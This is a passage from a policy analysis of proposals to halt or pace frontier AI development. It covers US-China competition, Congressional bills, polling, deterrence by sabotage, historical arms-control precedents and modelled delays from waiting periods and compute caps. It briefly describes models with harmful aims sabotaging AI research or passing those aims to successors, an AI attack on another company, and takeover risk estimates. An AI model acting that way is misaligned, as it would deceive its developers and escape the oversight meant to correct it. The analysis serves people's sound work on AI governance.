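The United Nations is another forum, but it has little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. More than 200 public figures then asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but an agreement by then now looks very unlikely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. China has been friendlier to international bodies and in 2025 proposed a new one for cooperation on AI. Both countries can veto any binding Security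 Council decision, so the UN could give more legitimacy to an agreement between them but could not impose one.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and said some people put it at two. These estimates may differ partly because a comparison of public models leaves out those that American companies have not yet released, which can make the lead look shorter than it is.

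The lead in compute is larger. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That may be around a tenth of the world's frontier AI chips, though the comparison is crude because the chips differ in power.

American policy could narrow this gap quickly. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip in question. If each chip had matched an H100, the sales would have increased China's stock by more than 40%. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

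A long lead gives the United States more room to slow down alone. Amodei warned in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. But a long lead also makes a mutual halt less attractive to the leader, as Trump concluded after the summit when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A close race might therefore make Washington more willing to sign an agreement, but Gan's model suggests it would also make the agreement harder to enforce.

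### What Congress could do

Several members of Congress want stronger rules than either Trump or the companies have accepted. The table lists the main proposals as of December 4, 2026. All entries except the Sanders bill are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Main measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until federal rules exist | Proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September |
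| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Led by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat; the original Republican co-author has not signed on |

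None of these is law, and only the Sanders bill contains a halt. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit the growth of capabilities or the resources that go into frontier models. The center could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A law passed next spring would take full effect in late 2028, later than several forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

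Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one by one, as Amodei proposes and as much of this legislation would require. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a government might approve companies that continue to take the same risks. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but it applies less to a limit on resources, which inspectors can measure without knowing what a model might do.

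Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

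Only the president can negotiate a treaty with China, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. Unless Trump's position changes, an American commitment to an international halt will probably have to wait until January 2029, when his term ends. Until then, Congress could fund verification and give regulators the power to stop training runs.

### What voters want

Polls find large majorities for or against a pause, depending on the alternative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* report surveys that asked about a pause by itself. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group that organized the 2023 open letter. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) instead reports a survey in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between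 two policies at a time.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Whether to support a "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until the rules are stricter | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
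| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |

Only about one voter in five chose a ban when strict standards were also an option. The question stated explicitly that these standards would prevent AI from escaping human control. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, so the wording may have made the choice too easy. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. A government that took this condition literally might have to impose a long halt.

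Public worry about AI is widespread but did not obviously grow during 2026. In February, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, a poll with slightly different wording found 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

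Competition still matters to people when they consider a complete halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on 2,051 interviews in mid-September, found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Yet in a poll that month, 68% of voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill for an AI pause, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Many people seem to like the idea of a pause but would not want their country to pause alone.

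AI has also become an important election issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll is weak evidence of support for a halt, because data centers also raise concerns about electricity bills and water. A new group, Irreplaceable, has started a campaign of at least $1 million to stop all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects the political resistance to "break dramatically" once it starts to give way.

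### What if a country refuses?

Countries that agreed to a halt could deny advanced chips to those that did not, as MIRI's draft proposes. This could work against almost any country except the United States and China. Members of Congress want to increase pressure on China now by adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Such controls slow a rival down and give Washington something to offer in negotiations, but Washington could not offer to lift a permanent ban. A permanent ban would also support Beijing's suspicion that the United States talks about safety in order to stay ahead.

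In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a major power. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this should deter every country from trying. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and bomb the data centers as a last resort.

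The three authors think this situation already partly exists, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other which projects would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities and allowing some inspection.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 90 and a mutual halt 60. Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability s and leaves the racing country with 40. Racing alone stops being worthwhile when

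90(1 − s) + 40s ≤ 60

so s must be at least 60%. Deterrence could therefore work even if neither government was very worried about catastrophe, as long as each feared the other's victory. That is its main advantage over an appeal to common danger.

Sabotage is unlikely to succeed that often. The attacker would have to know when a project was getting close, and an intelligence explosion may look from outside like a data center operating normally. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and foreign spies would usually know less. A government might attack a harmless project on weak evidence, or wait for clear evidence and attack too late.

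The effects of sabotage also might not last. Bombs can destroy chips, but the researchers would still know their algorithms and might have copies of the model elsewhere. Once a government expected attacks, it could put data centers underground or spread them over many sites. A rival would then have to keep attacking, with a growing risk of war between nuclear powers. The rival might decide that this was too dangerous, and its threats would deter less if the other side suspected that.

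The two sides would also need to agree on what would justify an attack. Companies now use AI to improve AI, and there is no agreed line between this and a bid for dominance. If China damaged an American data center tomorrow, a president who considers the danger a hoax would probably see it as an attempt to take the lead and might retaliate in kind. Sabotage is easier to justify after a treaty has defined a violation and inspectors have found one. The threat of sabotage is therefore more promising as a way to enforce a halt that both countries have accepted than as a substitute for agreement.

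## Have dangerous technologies been held back before?

Scientists and governments have held back several dangerous technologies, some of them for decades. The table compares five well-known attempts.

| | Who restrained whom | How anyone checked | How long it lasted | Who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA | Biologists restrained themselves | No inspections | Seven months, followed by safety rules | Nobody known during the pause; a California laboratory broke the later rules |
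| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments restrained themselves and each other | No inspections | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union, from the start |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five nuclear powers kept their weapons; other members promised not to get any | International inspectors and national spies | Since 1970 | Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning | Governments restrained scientists and clinics | National authorities only | Since the late 1990s | No confirmed case |
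| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Governments restrained chemical companies | Official reports and measurements of the air | Since 1989 | Smugglers in the 1990s and factories in eastern China in the 2010s |

### A pause among scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria. Some feared they might create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, according to the National Library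 of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976.

Many scientists objected to the pause, but everyone observed it, as Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a small violation could have gone unnoticed. But scientists had to give up little, because the pause covered only some experiments and lasted seven months. Scientists now overwhelmingly think that this research posed no danger.

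Money soon made restraint harder. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months into the pause, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones and only later destroyed them. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, legally avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene.

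Berg doubted that another conference like Asilomar could settle questions in which people had strong economic interests. AI companies have such interests, and they did not stop when the 2023 open letter called for a pause.

### Two treaties, one without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but gives nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet ran an offensive program the whole time. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed since the treaty began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. A senior official of Biopreparat, the organization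 behind much of the work, defected the same year. *Nuclear blindness* reports that the United States and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about the program in 1993.

Attempts to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons failed. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft inspection agreement, partly because it thought inspections would give a false impression that the ban could be verified, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. Verification is hard because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

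Nuclear weapons have been easier to control. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that people generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit, because many countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally or did not want the bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian use, but they missed a large secret program in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

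The treaty's more serious weakness as a precedent for halting AI is that it stopped other countries from catching up but did not stop the leaders, who went on to build tens of thousands more warheads. In 1946, the United States had proposed something closer to a halt, the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international organization. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have drawn the lesson for AI that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. China objected to Amodei's proposal on much the same grounds.

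### Cloned people and ozone

Soon after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned cloning people. Efforts to agree on a worldwide treaty failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, while others wanted to allow it (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). In 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration on human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. From 2008 to 2011, UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, considered a binding ban, but it dropped the idea.

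Thirty years after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. This is encouraging because there was no binding global treaty or international inspectors to prevent it. But cloning often fails in animals and could harm both mother and child, and infertile couples have other treatments. Countries therefore had little to lose by giving it up, whereas they could not agree to give up embryo research, which promised new medical treatments.

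The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies were already selling in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in 1987. At first they promised only to halve production by the end of the century, but as substitutes improved they agreed to end it by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

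Most countries complied with the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The ozone layer could survive a five-year delay in detecting a violation, but under a halt on AI, a violator might need much less time than that to take the lead.

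### What helped restraint succeed?

Five conditions seem to have helped, though no case had all of them.

| | Few capable actors | Visible facilities | Substitutes | Low economic value | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, at first | No | Partly, safer experiments | At first | Yes, of a possible accident |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes, other weapons | Yes | Weak |
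| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Partly, a nuclear-armed ally | Yes for bombs, no for reactors | Yes, after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis |
| Human cloning | No | No | Yes, fertility treatment | Yes | Yes, after Dolly |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, and anyone can measure the gas | Yes | No | Yes, after the ozone hole |

People are less eager to break a ban on a technology that has substitutes or little value, and cheating is harder when few actors are capable of it and their facilities are visible. The bans on cloning held mainly because hardly anyone wanted to break them. Nuclear controls worked fairly well even against countries that wanted the bomb, because uranium plants are hard to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention failed where a government was determined to break it and could hide its work. The low economic value of biological weapons did not deter the Soviet Union, which wanted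 them for war.

Fear helps governments agree, but only if they all share it. The ozone hole threatened everyone, and any scientist with the right instruments could confirm it. The Soviet government hid the cause of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, so the accident did much less to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why countries often refuse arms inspections. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see military secrets. The inspecting country could use those secrets in a war, which makes the inspected country less safe.

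In their model, a government that has promised not to arm decides whether to cheat. In each period it has a chance λ of completing the weapon, and if it does not, monitors have a chance τ of catching it. Cheating costs k, a completed weapon is worth G, and S is the most that the agreement can offer for complying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λ · G − k

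The government loses the benefits of the agreement if monitors catch it, and also if it completes the weapon, because everyone then finds out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agreement is worth 20 to the government (S), the weapon is worth 60 (G), and each period of cheating costs 1 (k). If the chance of finishing the weapon in each period (λ) is 10%, monitors need to catch at least 17% of attempts per period. If the government can work twice as fast, they need to catch 44%. Suppose also that any inspection good enough to catch more than 30% would reveal so many secrets that the other side would be tempted to attack. An agreement is then possible only in the slow case. A halt on AI could begin in the slow case and end up in the fast one, because in Gan's model cheating gets faster as the halt goes on.

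In the model, an agreement would always be possible without this trade-off, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore looked at whether the trade-off had blocked real agreements. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm the suspension, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

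Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count while shipyards built them. They did not limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspections could have revealed the switch. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

In the 1980s, American officials negotiating a missile treaty with the Soviet Union first proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 instead used a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

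Data centers that serve ordinary customers hold fewer military secrets than a missile factory, but they hold valuable models, and armies and spy agencies may rent chips in the same buildings. AI verification equipment that reports only violations would work like the sensor at the missile factory. A neutral inspectorate could also help, though after Iraq both governments would worry about spies joining it.

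Coe and Vaynman mention another solution that closely resembles a low compute cap. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made a secret motorized army much easier to spot. But they would have lost the economic value of cars and trucks. MIRI's draft would similarly forbid many harmless training runs.

This argument explains why governments can fail to cooperate even when both would gain from an agreement. It does not apply to a government that prefers racing to an agreement, as Trump seemed to in September.

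### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people often slow valuable technologies because of safety or ethics, without any global agreement. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human genetic engineering and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also stall when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure to build a technology is weaker than people commonly think.

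Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, studied three cases in more detail: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Yet scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be very strong when regulators enforce them, and that opponents still cite accidents such as Fukushima years later.

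It also gives the best reason to doubt these examples. A cooler planet benefits everyone, but companies can't charge for it the way an AI company can charge for its model, so the AI company has a much stronger reason to continue. The group lists eleven more plausible cases, including CFCs, in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, but has not investigated them.

Matthijs Maas, who studies how law can govern AI, has compiled a longer list of about 160 possible cases of restraint, though many still need much more research. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. People tend to forget bombs that were never built, so they may underestimate how common restraint is. But Maas does not think AI is an easy case. Restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop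 with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first of these conditions does not fit AI, because companies have had something to sell at nearly every stage of its development.

### How does AI compare?

| Condition | For | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Few companies can train a frontier model, and fewer still can make the chips | Anyone can download older models, and better algorithms need fewer chips | Partly met |
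| Visible facilities | The largest data centers are hard to hide | Small clusters and copied software are easy to hide | Partly met |
| Substitutes | Existing models and specialized AI could provide many of the benefits | Nothing else would give a country the power it expects from superintelligence | Partly met |
| Low economic value | An AI that nobody can control would be worth nothing to its owner | Each step toward it has been profitable enough to attract huge investment | Not met |
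| Shared fear | OpenAI's models attacked another company in July | The harm was limited, and Trump still called the danger a hoax | Partly met |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls nuclear non-proliferation one of the clearest precedents for governing AI. The comparison works best for chips because, like enriched uranium, they come from a few expensive plants that governments can watch. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, also sees the chip supply chain as a significant source of leverage in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, but thinks restraint would face serious barriers even with strong political will.

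The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model exists. Each bomb needs its own uranium, but one stolen model can run on any number of suitable computers. Bomb-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, while companies worldwide buy AI chips for ordinary work. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear power plant becomes recognizable early in its construction, but a data center that trains an AI may look like one that updates a search engine.

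Nuclear non-proliferation and a halt to AGI development also differ in how many failures the world can tolerate. Four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty now have nuclear weapons, and most people would still call non-proliferation a partial success. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a halt that four countries evaded would be a failure.

Frontier training is therefore a little like making nuclear material, while research on algorithms is more like biology, where small laboratories matter and inspectors struggle to tell good purposes from bad ones. The history supports controlling chips now, but it gives much less reason to expect a research ban to stop a government determined to break it.

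### What the sample cannot show

These cases are weak evidence of how often restraint works, because people picked them in hindsight, mostly for their fame. Such a sample can miss successes, since a technology that engineers quietly dropped may leave no record, and it can include false ones, since a secret program can look like restraint. In 1985, for example, many people would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions that often occurred together.

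Most of the cases involved technologies that already existed. As an example of a ban that came before the technology, MIRI's draft cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. That protocol bans the weapons' use and transfer but not research, and armies had plenty of other weapons. A conditional halt would also need criteria for when it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

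Governments have halted at least one technology that was already earning its makers a lot of money. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, sold roughly $600 million worth in 1987, and governments ended that business under the Montreal Protocol. But they took more than eight years to do it in rich countries, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the replacements. None of the five cases involved an immediate halt to a technology on which its makers depended.

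AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a halt, but investors have also paid for future models. The companies have no substitute ready for those, unlike DuPont, which had new refrigerants to replace CFCs.

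## How much time would slowing down buy?

Pacing is less demanding for AI companies than a halt, because they can keep developing the new models their investors have paid for, only more slowly. The measures now under discussion would probably delay the automation of AI research by days, weeks or a few months. Whether that is enough depends on how long people need to make advanced AI safe, and on which part of the takeoff gets longer.

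### How pacing slows the loop

A company or a government can slow recursive self-improvement at several points in the loop.

A waiting period keeps a new frontier model out of the research that improves later models. The company's older models carry on with that research, so progress continues at the old speed until the period ends. Amodei wants a law that sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen it substantially. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests about nine months. With a wait that long, companies would often release a model to the public before using it for their own research, whereas today they use it for research first. A model with harmful aims would also have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage that research or pass its aims on to its successor.

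A cap on research compute limits how many experiments and AI researchers a company can run. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be giving its discoveries to its rivals. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data made by outside AI systems, because a customer could otherwise do part of the forbidden work for them.

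Delaying a training run postpones the next model, but companies can continue their research with the rest of their compute. Final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development compute, according to the blogger felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use. If a company needs one before it may continue, the delay lasts as long as the safety work takes, which could be no time or many years.

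### What the companies have done

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model gets its basic abilities from data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with security by January.

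Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period for every new model that advances the frontier. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure, since the company set the original training date and decides what counts as safety research. The delay was also not new, because Anthropic had told investors about it in October. These complaints are fair, though Tech Trenches admits that a false statement in a share prospectus could get the company into legal trouble. Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic could check the 14-day rule if they saw enough of its research. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

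OpenAI acted earlier, in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold but continued with smaller training runs, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI's reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, could reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that in September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

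Google appears not to have slowed down. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was behind the recent leap in the company's models, and that "being at the frontier is priority zero". *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also promised to keep humans overseeing the process because of the danger of losing control. Oversight may make each step safer, but it doesn't set a limit on how fast the models improve.

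### How much delay each measure gives

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate what Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposed law would achieve.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
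| Waiting period of 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

Each figure is the middle of a wide range, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. The estimate for the longer waiting period also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress will almost certainly not pass such a law by then, and Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could use smaller upgrades immediately. The law Amodei describes would probably gain less time than Lifland estimates, unless the agency soon lengthened the waiting period.

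The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps its rule for the whole takeoff, but Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The rule would also do little to slow the field if Anthropic's rivals did not adopt it.

A six-week delay gains only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. When Anthropic starts the run in January, it can use everything its researchers have learned since November, so the model should be better than one started then. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. But the delay was also meant to protect the finished model from theft, and that could be worth much more than a few days.

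OpenAI's August pause had the same weakness, since smaller training runs continued. If Lifland's result for Anthropic also applies to OpenAI, the pause gained days rather than weeks. The September pause may have gained more time because it also stopped evaluations, which researchers need to tell whether a change has worked.

Slower growth in compute would have a larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how compute affects the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, so does task length. If AI can do 12-hour tasks and this length doubles every seven months, it would take about 26 months to reach 160-hour tasks, roughly a month of work. With compute growing half as fast, it would take about 52 months. But the model assumes that AI cannot set off an explosion through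 better software alone, and pacing is mainly meant for the case where it can.

### A longer window or a later one?

A delay can make the response window longer, or it can move the same short window to a later date. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each generation of models takes eight months of research at the original speed and doubles the speed of research once the company can use it. The table shows the month in which each generation arrives.

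| Generation | No rule | Three-month waiting period for every generation | One three-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 18 |

Suppose generation 3 gives the first clear warning and generation 4 can do irreversible harm. Without a rule, people have one month to respond. The pause delays both generations by three months, so people still have one month. The waiting period gives them two months. Its delays also accumulate, because each late model delays the next. Generation 2 arrives 1.5 months late and generation 4 arrives four months late, a delay longer than the waiting period.

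A waiting period causes little delay if takeoff is slow, because the newest model is then not much better at research than the one before it. The AI Futures Project notes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

A pause could even shorten the window. Chip factories and researchers keep working during a pause on large training runs, so companies could advance faster once it ended. People in the field call this an overhang. If an overhang made research 10% faster in the example, generation 4 would arrive in month 16.6 instead of month 18, and people would have about 27 days to respond. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up after the limit suddenly ends or someone evades it. A government could reduce the risk of a sudden end by raising the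 limit gradually.

felipecalerof makes a related criticism of the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter proposed. Safety work is most useful shortly before a danger appears, when researchers can study systems much like the dangerous ones and get help from capable AI. A slowdown should therefore start before this period and continue all the way through it. Nobody knows exactly when the period begins, so felipecalerof prefers a limit that rises slowly and that governments can tighten as they learn more.

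Moving the window can still help if people prepare in the meantime. In the earlier example of a system that could do irreversible harm within 90 days, the response came 15 days too late. An early pause would not have slowed that system, but governments could have used the pause to agree on a plan. If that had cut the time they needed to decide on a shutdown from 30 days to 5, they would have had 10 days to spare.

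### Compute caps or safety cases?

Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects more from caps on research compute. Both approaches have a serious weakness.

A fixed share of compute is easy to measure, but it adds most of the extra time early in the takeoff, when AI is less capable. The AI Futures Project would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. A rule based on risk would slow companies most when the risk was highest. It would also reward choices that a speed limit does not, such as using a less efficient design that people understand better, or withdrawing a model caught trying to give its successor the wrong aims.

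In August the project described how such a rule could work. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. To illustrate, the project assumed that a takeoff at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40% total risk allows each company roughly 1% per month. The chance that none of the three causes a takeover over 17 months would be 0.99 to the power of 51, or about 60%. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

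Nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk of takeover, so the assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies with a great deal of money at stake tried to persuade them that their models were safe. A government could also use the process to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a cap that applies equally to everyone. The project called this approach ideal if governments could carry it out well, but by December it was arguing that safety cases are not the right way to pace AI now.

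According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead. The second condition means the policy protects people least in a close race.

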